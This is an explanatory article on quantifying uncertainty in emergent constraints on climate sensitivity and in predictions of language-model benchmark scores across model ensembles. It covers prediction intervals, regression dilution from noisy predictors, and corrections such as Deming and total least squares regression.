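# Uncertainty quantification for emergent constraints and noisy benchmark predictors

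## Predicting an unmeasured quantity from a line fitted across models

An emergent constraint is a relation across climate models between a quantity scientists can observe today and one they cannot, usually because it lies in the future. Researchers plot the two quantities against each other with one point per model, fit a line, and use a real-world measurement of the first quantity to predict the second. Forecasters of AI capabilities do much the same with test scores across language models. In both fields the prediction comes with a range, and a range that is too narrow makes the prediction look more certain than it is.

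### Climate models and climate sensitivity

A climate model is a computer program that solves equations for the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice on a grid. Clouds and other processes smaller than a grid cell need approximate rules, and modellers can defend several different rules for the same process. Groups around the world have therefore built a few dozen models that share much of their physics but give different futures under the same emissions (Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues, 2020, *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities*). A set of such models is called an ensemble, and typically has only 10 to 40 members. Most emergent constraints come from the ensembles of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which the groups run a common list of experiments. CMIP5 and CMIP6 are its fifth and sixth phases.

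The models disagree on equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS), which is how much the globe eventually warms after a lasting doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. The climate takes thousands of simulated years to settle, so modellers usually estimate ECS from a shorter run. They abruptly quadruple the carbon dioxide, run the model for 150 years, plot the planet's remaining energy imbalance against the warming so far, fit a line, extend it to zero imbalance, and halve the resulting warming. Schlund, Lauer and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5*, cite an estimate that this method gives a value about 6% below the true equilibrium value. They report that ECS ranges from 2.1 to 4.7 K across CMIP5 and from 1.8 to 5.6 K across CMIP6 (one kelvin, K, is the same size as one degree Celsius).

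Nobody can measure the real planet's ECS directly. For decades the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave a "likely" range of 1.5 to 4.5 K. Its 2021 report narrowed this to 2.5 to 4 K, with a best estimate of 3 K (Williamson, Cox and colleagues, 2024, *Testing the assumptions in emergent constraints*).

### The three steps

The method fits a line $y = a + bx$ across the ensemble, where $x$ is the predictor (the observable quantity) and $y$ is the response (the quantity to predict). It then uses the target's observed $x$ to predict $y$, with an interval around the prediction. The target is the case the prediction is for, which in climate work is the real Earth.

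Snow is an easy example. It reflects sunlight, so when warming melts it, the darker ground absorbs more heat and warms further. Models differ nearly threefold in how strong this feedback will be under climate change. The same feedback occurs every spring, when satellites can measure it, and models with a strong spring effect also have a strong long-term one. Williamson and colleagues show that this relation holds across three generations of models, which is unusually good for an emergent constraint. It works because the same process drives both quantities and its strength varies a lot between models.

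### The regression and its interval

For an ensemble of $n$ models, write $x_i$ and $y_i$ for the predictor and response of model $i$. The standard statistical model is

$$y_i = a + b x_i + e_i, \qquad e_i \sim N(0, \sigma^2).$$

Here $a$ is the intercept, $b$ is the slope, and $e_i$ is the vertical gap between model $i$ and the line, which follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Ordinary least squares (OLS) picks the $a$ and $b$ that make the sum of the squared vertical gaps as small as possible:

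$$b = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2}, \qquad a = \bar{y} - b\bar{x},$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the ensemble averages. Only vertical gaps count, so the method has no place for the possibility that a dot sits too far left or right. The estimate of $\sigma$ is the residual standard deviation $s$:

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{n-2} \sum (y_i - a - b x_i)^2.$$

The divisor is $n-2$ because fitting the two numbers $a$ and $b$ has already pulled the line towards the dots.

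For a new case with predictor value $x$, the central prediction is $\hat{y} = a + bx$. Its standard error, and the interval around it, are

$$\text{se}(x) = s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x - \bar{x})^2}{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2}}, \qquad \hat{y} \pm t_{n-2}\,\text{se}(x).$$

The 1 under the square root represents the new case's own distance from the line, which would remain even if we knew the line exactly. The $1/n$ term represents uncertainty about the line's overall height. The last term represents uncertainty about its slope. It is zero at the average predictor value and grows with distance from it, because a small error in slope shifts the line most at its ends. The statistics text *Prediction Intervals* notes that the height and slope terms both shrink toward zero as $n$ grows, leaving a standard error of roughly $s$.

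The multiplier $t_{n-2}$ sets the level of the interval and accounts for $s$ being estimated from only a few models. For a 90% interval, it is 1.76 with 16 models and 1.64 with a very large ensemble.

The formula gives the prediction interval, which is the range for one new case. Removing the 1 gives the confidence band, which covers only the uncertainty of the line. An emergent constraint needs the prediction interval because the real Earth is one new case.

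According to Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response*, the formula holds only if the new $x$ lies within the range of the data, the relation is linear, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. For climate models, the most obviously doubtful condition is independence, because many models share computer code.

### A worked example from temperature variability

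Cox, Huntingford and Williamson (2018), in *Emergent constraint on equilibrium climate sensitivity from global temperature variability*, predicted ECS from how much global temperature jitters from year to year. They began with a one-line model of the climate:

$$C\frac{dT}{dt} + \lambda T = Q.$$

$T$ is the departure of global temperature from its long-run level, $C$ is the heat capacity of the climate system, $Q$ is the random push of the weather, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly the planet sheds extra heat as it warms. A planet with a small $\lambda$ sheds heat poorly. Its ECS is therefore high, because ECS is the extra heating from doubled carbon dioxide, $Q_{2\times}$, divided by $\lambda$. Its temperature also wanders further from the average and takes longer to come back. Solving the equation for purely random pushes with standard deviation $\sigma_Q$ turns this into a straight-line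 relation:

$$\text{ECS} = \sqrt{2}\,\frac{Q_{2\times}}{\sigma_Q}\,\Psi, \qquad \Psi = \frac{\sigma_T}{\sqrt{-\ln \alpha}}.$$

The predictor, $\Psi$, combines the standard deviation of yearly temperature, $\sigma_T$, with the correlation between one year's temperature and the next, $\alpha$. Both can be calculated directly from a temperature record.

Cox and colleagues computed $\Psi$ for 16 CMIP5 models, one from each modelling centre. To remove the warming trend, they slid a 55-year window across 1880 to 2016 and subtracted a linear fit within each window. The theoretical slope was 12.2 and the fitted slope was 12.1. That agreement is a little less impressive than it looks, because they had tried a range of window widths, and 55 years gave both the narrowest final range and the best match to theory. Still, they had a physical reason to expect a linear relationship before they fitted one,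 and many emergent constraints have much weaker theoretical support.

Williamson and Sansom (2019), in *How are emergent constraints quantifying uncertainty and what do they leave behind?*, refitted the relation with a Bayesian method that, in its basic form, coincides with OLS. Their numbers are convenient for working through the arithmetic:

| Quantity | Value | Standard deviation of that value |
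|---|---|---|
| Observed $\Psi$ of the real Earth | 0.13 | 0.016 |
| Intercept $a$ | 1.23 | 0.46 |
| Slope $b$ | 12.06 | 2.62 |
| Residual standard deviation | 0.59 K | 0.12 K |

The central estimate is $1.23 + 12.06 \times 0.13 = 2.8$ K.

The intercept and slope are each very uncertain, but their errors mostly cancel because a steeper line through the same points has to start lower. Williamson and Sansom put the correlation between intercept and slope at −0.95. Combining the figures at $\Psi = 0.13$ gives a standard deviation of about 0.17 K for the height of the line. Adding the variance from residual scatter brings the total standard deviation to about 0.61 K, compared with 0.59 K from scatter alone. On these numbers, an ensemble ten times larger would hardly narrow the prediction.

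Cox and colleagues accounted for error in the observation by averaging the prediction over all plausible values of $\Psi$, weighting each by its probability given the temperature record. They reported an ECS of 2.8 K with a 66% range of 2.2 to 3.4 K. Schlund and colleagues later found that $\Psi$ explained 31% of the variance in ECS in their larger set of CMIP5 models, but only about 1% in CMIP6. The example therefore illustrates the method and does not provide a current estimate of ECS.

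### The same set-up for AI models

In AI forecasting, the ensemble is a collection of language models, the predictor is a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks), the response is performance on a harder task, and the target is a new model not yet tested on that task. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a system that fills in a model's missing benchmark scores from a few known ones, using a table of 84 models. Observational scaling laws, summarised in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), predict performance on more complex tasks from seven benchmark scores across 77 models. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026), predictions based on scores from other benchmarks ordered 83% of pairs of newer systems correctly. Because scores must lie between 0% and 100%, a straight line eventually predicts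 impossible values, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses an S-shaped curve instead. Unlike a climate scientist, an AI forecaster can usually run the harder test later and check the prediction. But the target is often stronger than any model in the ensemble, so the forecaster has to extend the line beyond the data, whereas the Earth's 0.13 lies within the range of the climate models.

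### Where uncertainty enters

A single interval around a prediction has to cover six different things.

1. Each model's predictor is noisy. Chaotic weather makes two runs of the same climate model differ (internal variability), so $\Psi$ from one run is only an estimate of that model's true value. In their 2024 paper, Williamson and colleagues picked one run per CMIP5 model at random, 1,000 times over. The correlation between $\Psi$ and ECS came out anywhere from 0.14 to 0.82, though neither extreme was typical. For a benchmark, the choice of questions is a comparable source of noise. Noise in the predictor also flattens the fitted slope, an effect known as regression dilution.

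2. Each model's response is noisy too. The usual ECS value comes from extending a line through 150 years of fluctuating temperatures. A score on a hard task may rest on a handful of attempts.

3. Models with the same true predictor value can still have different responses. This is residual scatter, and no amount of rerunning the models will remove it. The 0.59 K in the example is an upper-end figure for it, since OLS puts the noise in the predictor and the response into the same number.

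4. The ensemble has few models. That leaves the line uncertain, and shared code makes the effective number smaller still. It also makes lucky finds likely when researchers search through many candidate predictors. Williamson and Sansom filled a pretend ensemble of 43 models with 10,000 random outputs each, and the best correlation between two outputs was usually between 0.7 and 0.85. The correlation in the original 16-model constraint was 0.77. Its defence is the physical theory, which a random search does not have.

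5. The observation of the target has an error of its own, 0.016 in the example. Temperature records are short and have gaps, and the Earth has had only one run of its weather.

6. The target may follow a different relation from the ensemble. The usual calculation assumes that the Earth behaves like one more model from the same collection. Williamson and Sansom call that indefensible, because a process missing from every model could move the real climate off the line without any dot on the plot giving a hint of it. New AI models raise the same worry. The prediction errors in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* were smaller when the ensemble included models released close to the target's own date, which suggests that relations between scores drift over time. Even within existing data a neat line is far from guaranteed: Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream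 Tasks*, looked at predictions of task performance from training loss (a model's error on its training text, so a different predictor from a benchmark score) and found a close linear fit in only 39% of cases.

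## How noise in the predictor flattens the fitted line

Random error in the predictor, $\Psi$, shifts the climate models' points sideways on the plot and makes the OLS slope too shallow. Adding more models does not correct this. Random error in the response, ECS, shifts the points up or down but leaves the slope correct on average.

Noise in the predictor flattens the fitted line because extreme readings are usually extreme partly by chance. The model with the highest reading in an ensemble probably has a high true value, but noise probably also pushed its reading up. That noise does not affect the model's response, so points at the right-hand end of the plot tend to sit too far right for their height, and points at the left-hand end tend to sit too far left. This stretches the cloud of points horizontally, making the best-fit line flatter than the true one.

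### The derivation

Let $x$ be a model's true predictor value and $w$ the reading that a researcher actually has:

$$w = x + u, \qquad y = a + bx + e.$$

The noise $u$ averages zero, has the same variance for every model, and is unrelated to $x$ and to the scatter $e$. Statisticians call this classical error. It reasonably describes the noise in $\Psi$ when each climate model has a single run.

When a researcher regresses $y$ on $w$ in a large ensemble, the slope settles at the covariance of $w$ and $y$ divided by the variance of $w$. The covariance is

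$$\text{cov}(w, y) = \text{cov}(x + u,\; a + bx + e) = b\,\text{var}(x),$$

because $u$ is unrelated to everything in $y$. The variance of $w$ is $\text{var}(x) + \text{var}(u)$. The noise therefore enters the bottom of the fraction and leaves the top alone:

$$\text{fitted slope} \to \rho\, b, \qquad \rho = \frac{\text{var}(x)}{\text{var}(x) + \text{var}(u)}.$$

The factor $\rho$ is the reliability ratio, the share of variance in the readings that comes from real differences between models. It lies between 0 and 1. Medical statisticians also call it the intracluster correlation coefficient, the name used in *Reflection on modern methods*, a guide to planning repeat measurements.

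The intercept shifts too. If the true predictor values average $\mu$, the fitted intercept converges to $a + (1-\rho)b\mu$, so the line pivots about the ensemble's average point. The line is correct at that point, and its error grows with distance from it.

The lost slope also turns up as extra scatter. Noise in the predictor does not change the total variance of $y$, so whatever the flatter line fails to explain has to appear as distance from the line:

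$$\text{residual variance} \to \sigma^2 + (1-\rho)\,b^2\,\text{var}(x).$$

Carroll and Ruppert (2002) derive all three results in a short course based on their standard textbook, *Measurement Error in Nonlinear Models*. They also point out that classical noise leaves a true slope of zero at zero. The usual significance test for a slope therefore keeps its stated false-alarm rate, but it is less likely to detect a real relation.

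The idea goes back to a 1904 paper by the psychologist Charles Spearman, which the PMC Lab, a psychology research group, describes as the start of reliability theory. Spearman worked with correlations, which shrink by a factor of the square root of $\rho$ when only the predictor is noisy. Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* gives a short proof that the observed correlation is smaller than the true one, and notes that more observations alone will not close the gap.

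### An example with numbers

Suppose the true line passes through the origin with a slope of 2, and the scatter around it has a standard deviation (SD) of 1. Suppose also that the true predictor values have a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, and that the noise added to them has an SD of 0.5.

The reliability ratio is $1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8$, so the fitted slope is $0.8 \times 2 = 1.6$. The residual variance is $1 + 0.2 \times 4 \times 1 = 1.8$, so the residual SD is 1.34. The noisy predictor explains 64% of the variance in the response, compared with the 80% that the true predictor would explain.

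If all the quantities are normally distributed, a researcher cannot detect this flattening from the plot alone, because the dots look exactly like those from a noise-free predictor with a slope of 1.6 and a scatter of 1.34. Telling the two apart requires outside information about the noise, such as repeated runs.

Larger noise in the predictor flattens the fitted line more and increases the scatter around it. Carroll and Ruppert simulate 50 points with a true slope of 1, a residual SD of a third, and predictor noise with the same variance as the true predictor. According to the formulas, this noise lowers the slope to 0.5 and raises the residual SD from 0.33 to 0.78.

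The reliability ratio depends on the ensemble as well as on the measurement. Four climate models that behave almost identically will have a lower ratio than four very different ones, even with the same weather noise. Carroll and Ruppert therefore warn against borrowing a ratio from another data set. They compare two surveys that used the same food questionnaire, one of nurses around Boston and one of a national sample. The variance of the differences between measurements was 47 for the nurses and 45 for the national sample, so the questionnaire was about equally noisy in both. But the variance of the sums was 152 for the nurses and 296 for the national sample, whose real diets varied more. If these are sums and differences of two equally noisy answers, the reliability ratio of one answer is about 0.53 for the nurses and 0.74 for the national sample.

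### Berkson error, which leaves the slope alone

Some noise in a predictor does not flatten the line at all. Suppose an experimenter sets a thermostat to 22 °C and writes down 22, while the room is really at 21.6 or 22.3. McGill University's *Highlights / Key Concepts in NKNW4 Chapter 4* (1999) uses this example for what statisticians call Berkson error, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in 1950. Here the recorded value comes first and the true value scatters around it:

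$$x = w + u, \qquad u \text{ unrelated to } w.$$

Now $\text{cov}(w, y) = b\,\text{var}(w)$, and dividing by $\text{var}(w)$ gives $b$ exactly, so the fitted line is correct. The noise still adds $b^2\,\text{var}(u)$ to the residual variance, so the points lie further from the line.

The two equations look almost the same but differ in which quantity the noise is unrelated to. The readings are more spread out than the true values under classical error and less spread out under Berkson error. To tell which applies, Carroll and Ruppert suggest asking where the readings came from. A direct measurement that could give a different result if repeated points to classical error, while an assigned nominal value points to Berkson error, as when a study gives every worker in the same job the same estimated exposure to a chemical. Carroll and Ruppert add that real cases can mix the two.

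By that test, the noise in a climate model's $\Psi$ or an AI model's benchmark score is mostly classical, and it flattens slopes.

Values predicted by a regression are an important exception. *Berkson Error* (Arslan, 2026) describes using such predictions as inputs to further analyses, for example hormone levels estimated from the day of the menstrual cycle. In Arslan's simulations, the slopes were unbiased without correction, because a regression pulls its predictions towards the average just far enough for the true values to scatter evenly around them. A missing benchmark score that a forecaster predicts from a model's other scores should behave similarly, provided the regression is a good one.

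Researchers can also use this on purpose. *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses* (2022) describes a method that replaces each noisy reading with the best estimate of the true value behind it, which turns classical error into Berkson error. For one normally distributed predictor, that estimate is

$$\hat{x} = \mu + \rho\,(w - \mu).$$

Shrinkage multiplies a reading's distance from the ensemble average by the reliability ratio, which moves the reading part of the way back to the average. With a ratio of 0.8 and an ensemble average of zero, a reading of 2 becomes 1.6. This shrunken reading is central to deciding when dilution, the flattening of the fitted line, makes a prediction inaccurate.

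### When the predictor and the response share their errors

The derivation assumed that noise in the predictor has nothing to do with errors in the response. This fails in a common type of emergent constraint, where the same simulation supplies both. Let $v$ be the error in the measured response. The fitted slope then settles at

$$\frac{b\,\text{var}(x) + \text{cov}(u, v)}{\text{var}(x) + \text{var}(u)} = \rho\, b + (1-\rho)\, g, \qquad g = \frac{\text{cov}(u, v)}{\text{var}(u)}.$$

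The slope $g$ is what we would get by regressing the errors in the response on the errors in the predictor. The fitted slope is therefore a weighted average of the true slope and $g$. Ordinary dilution is the special case $g = 0$.

Sansom, Stephenson and Bracegirdle (2017), in *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations*, work this out for Arctic warming. The predictor is each climate model's average winter temperature in the recent past, and the response is the model's warming by the end of the century, which is its future temperature minus that same past temperature. If chance makes the simulated past half a degree too warm, the predictor rises by half a degree and the warming falls by the same amount. So $g = -1$, and the noise pulls the slope towards −1 instead of zero.

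With the reliability ratio still at 0.8, a true slope of 2 would give a fitted slope of 1.4, lower than the 1.6 from ordinary dilution. A true slope of −0.5 would give −0.6, which is steeper than the truth. A true slope of zero would give −0.2, so shared noise can produce a relation where none exists, which classical noise cannot do. Sansom and colleagues find that the bias is largest when internal variability is large compared with the real differences between models, or when each model has few runs to average.

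Errors can also shift both quantities in the same direction. If a badly worded prompt lowers an AI model's scores on two benchmarks, $g$ is positive, and the fitted slope between those benchmarks may look less diluted than it is, or even too steep.

### When a flattened line still predicts correctly

Nijsse (2020), in *Theory-based emergent constraints on climate sensitivities*, looked for dilution in the temperature-variability constraint of Cox and colleagues. In theory, the line relating ECS to $\Psi$ should pass through the origin. The fitted line has an intercept of 1.23 K, which is consistent with dilution because a flattened line would cross the axis too high. Nijsse refitted the relation with a method that allows for noise in $\Psi$, using all 49 available runs. The slope rose from about 12.1 to 14.5, and the intercept fell to just under 0.9 K. The earlier match between the fitted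 slope and the theoretical 12.2 therefore looks partly lucky, although slopes of 12 and 14.5 are hardly distinguishable with a standard error of 2.6. The predicted range for ECS barely changed, from 2.2–3.4 K to 2.1–3.3 K.

The fitted slope can therefore be a sixth too low while the prediction is almost unaffected. Measuring how strongly the response varies with the predictor requires the true slope, whereas making a prediction requires the expected response given a particular reading. Whether the flattened line gives that expected response depends on the target.

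Go back to the example and suppose the target's reading is 2. The fitted line always gives $1.6 \times 2 = 3.2$.

**The target comes from the same population and has the same noise.** A reading of 2 is high, so it probably contains some upward noise, and the best estimate of the true value is 1.6. The expected response is $2 \times 1.6 = 3.2$, which matches the fitted line because its flattened slope already discounts high readings. Carroll, Delaigle and Hall show in *Nonparametric Prediction in Measurement Error Models* that, for curves as well as straight lines, a forecaster rarely needs to deal with measurement error if the future reading has the same kind of error as the sample.

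**The target's reading is exact.** Now 2 is the true value, so the right answer is $2 \times 2 = 4$, but the line still gives 3.2. No real measurement is exact, but the target's reading can be less noisy than the others. For example, an AI lab might test its new model on thousands of questions and compare it with older models that others tested on a hundred. The opposite error occurs when a line is fitted to precise readings and applied to a noisy one. The line is then too steep, so its predictions vary too much with the reading. Medical researchers, for example, once developed a risk equation from trial patients whose blood pressure was the average of six measurements, for use in clinics where doctors usually take one.

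Carroll and colleagues describe this kind of mismatch, in which the data come from several laboratories and the future observation comes from another. They show that the data can still determine a prediction, but only if the forecaster can estimate how noisy that observation is.

**The target comes from a population with a different average.** Suppose the target belongs to a newer generation of AI models whose true predictor values average 2 instead of 0, with the same spread and the same noise as before. Among these models a reading of 2 is ordinary, and there is no reason to think that luck raised it. The expected true value is 2, the expected response is 4, and the line gives 3.2. The shortfall is

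$$(1-\rho)\,b \times (\text{difference in averages}) = 0.2 \times 2 \times 2 = 0.8,$$

and it is the same at every reading. Equal noise does not protect the forecaster here, because the line discounts high readings towards the old average.

Carroll and Ruppert give the same formula for comparing two groups. In their illustration, both groups follow one true line but differ in their average predictor value, and noise makes them appear to follow two different lines. If new AI models all do better on a hard task than the old line predicts, some or all of the gap could be dilution, which a forecaster could easily mistake for a change in the relation between the benchmarks.

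It is less clear whether the first case applies to the real Earth. It roughly does if the Earth behaves like one more climate model and each model contributes a single run about as long as the observed record, apart from any extra error in the thermometers. But this assumes that the Earth comes from the same population as the models, an assumption Williamson and Sansom reject.

### Why a corrected slope can overshoot

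If a target comes from the same population and has the same noise, correcting the slope but still inserting the noisy reading makes the prediction worse. In the example, the fitted slope of 1.6 and a reading of 2 give the right answer, 3.2. Replacing 1.6 with the true slope of 2 gives 4.

The flattened slope should be paired with the raw reading, or the true slope with the shrunken reading. Both pairings give 3.2. Sansom and colleagues show that the second pairing follows from an existing statistical framework for emergent constraints, which moves the Earth's observed value towards the models' average by an amount that depends on how precise the observation is. The overshoot comes from pairing the true slope with the raw reading, so that the shrinkage is applied to neither the slope nor the reading.

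This second pair takes more work because it requires estimates of the slope, the noise and the target population's average, but it adapts to the target. An exact reading needs no shrinking, so the answer becomes 4. Shrinking a reading from a newer generation towards that generation's average again gives the right answer.

Nijsse tested the two approaches on synthetic ensembles of 16 models. The true slope was 1, the true predictor values had an SD of 1, and both the scatter and the noise had an SD of 0.4. The target's reading had almost the same noise as the models' readings. OLS on one run per model gave an average slope of 0.86, matching the reliability ratio of $1/1.16$, yet its 90% intervals contained the true response 91% to 93% of the time. Nijsse also tried orthogonal regression, which minimises the perpendicular distances from the points to the line. Its slopes were closer to the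 truth, at 1.03 to 1.08, but its 90% intervals contained the true response only 83% to 87% of the time, probably partly because Nijsse combined the steeper line with an unshrunken reading.

Ignoring the noise in the reading makes the forecast much worse. Suppose a forecaster in the slope-2 example corrects the slope, inserts the raw reading of 2, and treats the true scatter of 1 as the only uncertainty. The resulting 90% interval is 2.4 to 5.6, but it would contain the responses of only about 70% of same-population targets with that reading.

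### The centre and the width of the interval

Dilution puts the centre of a prediction in the wrong place for some targets. It also widens the interval, because the residual SD rises as the slope falls. In the example, the full 90% prediction interval from a large ensemble is $3.2 \pm 1.645 \times 1.34$, or 1.0 to 5.4. A perfectly measured predictor would give $4 \pm 1.645$, which is a quarter narrower.

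The table shows how often the true response would fall outside the interval of 1.0 to 5.4 when a target has a reading of 2. A correct interval would have 5% of responses below it and 5% above it.

| Target | Correct centre | Centre from the line | Responses above the interval | Responses below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same population, same noise | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5% | 5% |
| Exact reading | 4.0 | 3.2 | 8% | 0.1% |
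| Population averaging 2, same noise | 4.0 | 3.2 | 15% | 1% |

With an exact reading, the interval's centre is off by 0.8, but its extra width compensates, so it contains the response 92% of the time, slightly more than it should. But almost all the misses occur when the response is above the interval, so a forecaster who cares mainly about unexpectedly high values, as one might for climate sensitivity or dangerous AI capabilities, would be worse off than the 92% suggests. *Prediction in Measurement Error Models* (Jiang and Ma, 2024) constructs intervals for noisy predictors by estimating the centre and the length separately, which makes sense because either can be wrong without the other.

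The interval's extra width is the same across the plot, but the error in its centre grows with distance from the ensemble's average. So for targets with exact readings, coverage falls from 92% at a reading of 2 to 84% at 3 and 73% at 4. If the ensemble's true values have a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, it will rarely contain a model as far out as 3 or 4, but a new AI model can easily be that far ahead of the older ones.

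## Estimating the noise and correcting the slope

An ensemble with one noisy reading per model contains too little information to recover the true slope. In *An Overview of Linear Structural Models in Errors in Variables Regression*, Gillard (2010) counts six unknowns in a straight-line relation with a noisy predictor: the average and variance of the true predictor values, the intercept, the slope, the noise variance, and the variance of the vertical scatter. If everything is normally distributed, the data supply only five useful numbers: two averages, two variances and a covariance.

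In the example with a true slope of 2, a large ensemble would give readings with a variance of 1.25, responses with a variance of 5, and a covariance of 2 between them. All three rows below fit these figures perfectly, so the figures alone can't determine which row is correct.

| True slope | Noise variance | Scatter variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 2.0 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 2.5 | 0.45 | 0 |

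Every slope from 1.6 to 2.5 is consistent with the data. The lower limit is the OLS slope. The upper limit is the variance of the response divided by the covariance, which is the reciprocal of the slope from regressing the predictor on the response. A slope outside these limits would require a negative variance. A forecaster needs one more fact, usually the noise variance, to choose a slope within them.

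Some methods seem to avoid this need. If the true predictor values have a skewed distribution, the skewness provides an extra equation. But Gillard describes simulations in which estimators that use skewness performed badly with 25 points, and the best of them became reliable only at 50, more than most climate ensembles have. Geometric mean regression, which is popular among fisheries scientists, estimates the slope as the square root of the ratio of response variance to predictor variance. In the example this gives exactly 2, but only because the scatter variance happens to equal the noise variance times the slope squared. If only the noise variance were halved, the method would give 2.1, although the true slope would still be 2.

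### Measuring the noise with repeated runs

The most direct way to measure the noise is to run the same climate model several times from slightly different starting conditions and see how much the readings differ. If model $i$ has $m_i$ runs with readings $w_{ij}$ and average $\bar{w}_i$, Carroll and Ruppert estimate the noise variance by pooling the differences:

$$\widehat{\text{var}}(u) = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j (w_{ij} - \bar{w}_i)^2}{\sum_i (m_i - 1)}.$$

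A model with only one run adds nothing to either sum. Nijsse used 49 runs of 16 models for the temperature-variability constraint, so the denominator is $49 - 16 = 33$. If the noise is normal, the standard error of the estimated variance is about $\sqrt{2/33}$, or 25%, of the variance.

Two runs per model are enough, in principle, to estimate the noise. The noise in one run is unrelated to the noise in the other, so the covariance between first and second runs across the ensemble is the variance of the true values, and the correlation between the runs is the reliability ratio. Brunner and Lim (2007), in *Structural equation models for regression with measurement error*, recommend measuring both the predictor and the response twice, with independent errors. This guarantees that the data determine the slope.

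Averaging repeated runs also reduces the noise, to a variance of $\text{var}(u)/k$ for $k$ runs. In the slope-2 example, averaging four runs per model would cut the noise variance from 0.25 to 0.0625, raising the reliability ratio from 0.8 to 0.94 and the OLS slope from 1.6 to 1.88. In Nijsse's synthetic ensembles, where the true slope was 1, the OLS slope rose from 0.86 with single runs to 0.99 with averages of 20. It reached only 0.91 when the synthetic models had as many runs as the real CMIP5 models, many of which have just one.

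### Borrowing the noise from large ensembles

When most models have one or two runs, researchers can estimate the noise from a few models that have many. Simpson, McKinnon and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Constraints on the Large-Scale Atmospheric Circulation and Regional Hydroclimate*, did this for several predictors, including the average winter latitude of the Southern Hemisphere jet stream from 1979 to 2014. They had 20 to 100 runs from each of five climate models. To estimate the noise for a model with, say, three runs, they drew three runs at random from one of these sets, averaged them, and subtracted the average of the whole set. They repeated this 1,000 times for each of the five models and took the standard deviation of all 5,000 differences.

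This assumes that the five models are typical of the rest. Simpson and colleagues found some differences in noise between the five models, and each model's estimate was uncertain even with dozens of runs. They still preferred the pooled estimate to one calculated from a single model's few runs.

They also tested a method that needs only one run. It draws 36 years at random from the run, with repeats allowed, recalculates the jet's average latitude, and does this 1,000 times to see how much the average varies. They compared the result with the actual spread between runs in the large sets and concluded that the method could be highly inaccurate. They explained that 36 years are too few to show the full range of a model's variability. Drawing years one at a time also breaks up slow swings that last several years, which can make the noise look too small.

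Using a single noise variance for all models is an approximation. It is doubtful for $\Psi$ because $\Psi$ depends on a standard deviation, whose sampling error grows with its size. Carroll and Ruppert suggest plotting the standard deviation of each subject's repeated readings against their average. If the trend in that plot varies by less than a factor of two, they accept equal noise. Their data on women's calorie intake failed this test, but passed after they took logarithms.

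### Dividing by the reliability ratio

Once the noise variance is known, the simplest correction divides the OLS slope by the reliability ratio:

$$\hat{b} = \frac{b_{\text{OLS}}}{\hat{\rho}} = \frac{\text{cov}(w, y)}{\text{var}(w) - \text{var}(u)}.$$

In the example, this gives $2/(1.25 - 0.25) = 2$. If the predictor and the response share errors, the covariance of those errors must also be subtracted from the numerator. Repeated runs can provide an estimate of this covariance too. Simpson and colleagues used their large ensembles to estimate the correlation between the errors.

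The correction becomes unstable when noise makes up most of the measured variance, because it then divides by a small difference between two uncertain numbers. Carroll and Ruppert give an example from a study of saturated fat and breast cancer, in which women recalled what they had eaten over 24 hours. After adjustment for other factors, the measured variance in fat intake was 0.217, and the noise variance, estimated from an outside survey, was 0.171. The correction changed the slope from −0.97 to −4.67, with a 95% interval from −10.37 to −1.38. With these figures, a noise variance 10% higher would have made the corrected slope steeper than −7. In a small ensemble, the estimated noise variance can even exceed the measured variance, which gives the corrected slope the wrong sign.

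### Deming regression

Deming regression needs only the ratio of the vertical variance to the horizontal variance:

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{variance of vertical errors}}{\text{variance of horizontal errors}}.$$

The horizontal errors are the noise in the predictor. The vertical errors must include both noise in the response and residual scatter. The slope is then

$$\hat{b} = \frac{s_{yy} - \lambda s_{ww} + \sqrt{(s_{yy} - \lambda s_{ww})^2 + 4\lambda s_{wy}^2}}{2 s_{wy}},$$

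where $s_{ww}$ and $s_{yy}$ are the variances of the readings and responses, and $s_{wy}$ is their covariance. In the example, $\lambda = 1/0.25 = 4$ and the slope is 2. Some guides, including *Deming Regression*, define the ratio the other way up. Entering 1/4 in the formula above would give 2.45.

With $\lambda = 1$, the method becomes orthogonal regression, which goes back to an 1878 paper by R. J. Adcock. This assumes the two error variances are equal, which depends on the units. Orthogonal regression gives a slope of 2.31 in the example. If we record the predictor in units a tenth the size, fit the line again and convert back, the slope is 1.62. Gillard points out that the problem disappears if the user rescales $\lambda$ along with the data.

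### Total least squares and overcorrection

Deming regression assumes the same noise for every model. Total least squares, in the weighted form that Simpson and colleagues used, lets the noise differ, so a model with ten runs can count for more than a model with one. It chooses $a$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\sum_i \frac{(y_i - a - b w_i)^2}{\sigma_{y,i}^2 + b^2 \sigma_{x,i}^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_{x,i}$ and $\sigma_{y,i}$ are the standard deviations of the noise in model $i$'s predictor and response. The numerator is the squared vertical gap between a point and the line, and the denominator is the variance that noise alone would give that gap. The denominator contains $b^2$ because moving a point sideways by $u$ changes its vertical gap by $bu$.

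But residual scatter also creates vertical gaps, and this formula has no term for it. If the user enters only measurement noise, the method treats all the scatter as measurement noise and makes the line too steep. In the slope-2 example with an exactly measured response, $\sigma_y$ is zero, so the formula minimises horizontal distances. It gives a slope of 2.5, the upper limit of the range the data allow, even though the user entered the right noise variance for the predictor.

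The table shows how the answer changes with the vertical variance that the user enters, when the correct value is 1.

| Vertical variance entered | Fitted slope |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 |
| 0.25 | 2.31 |
| 0.5 | 2.17 |
| 1 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.84 |

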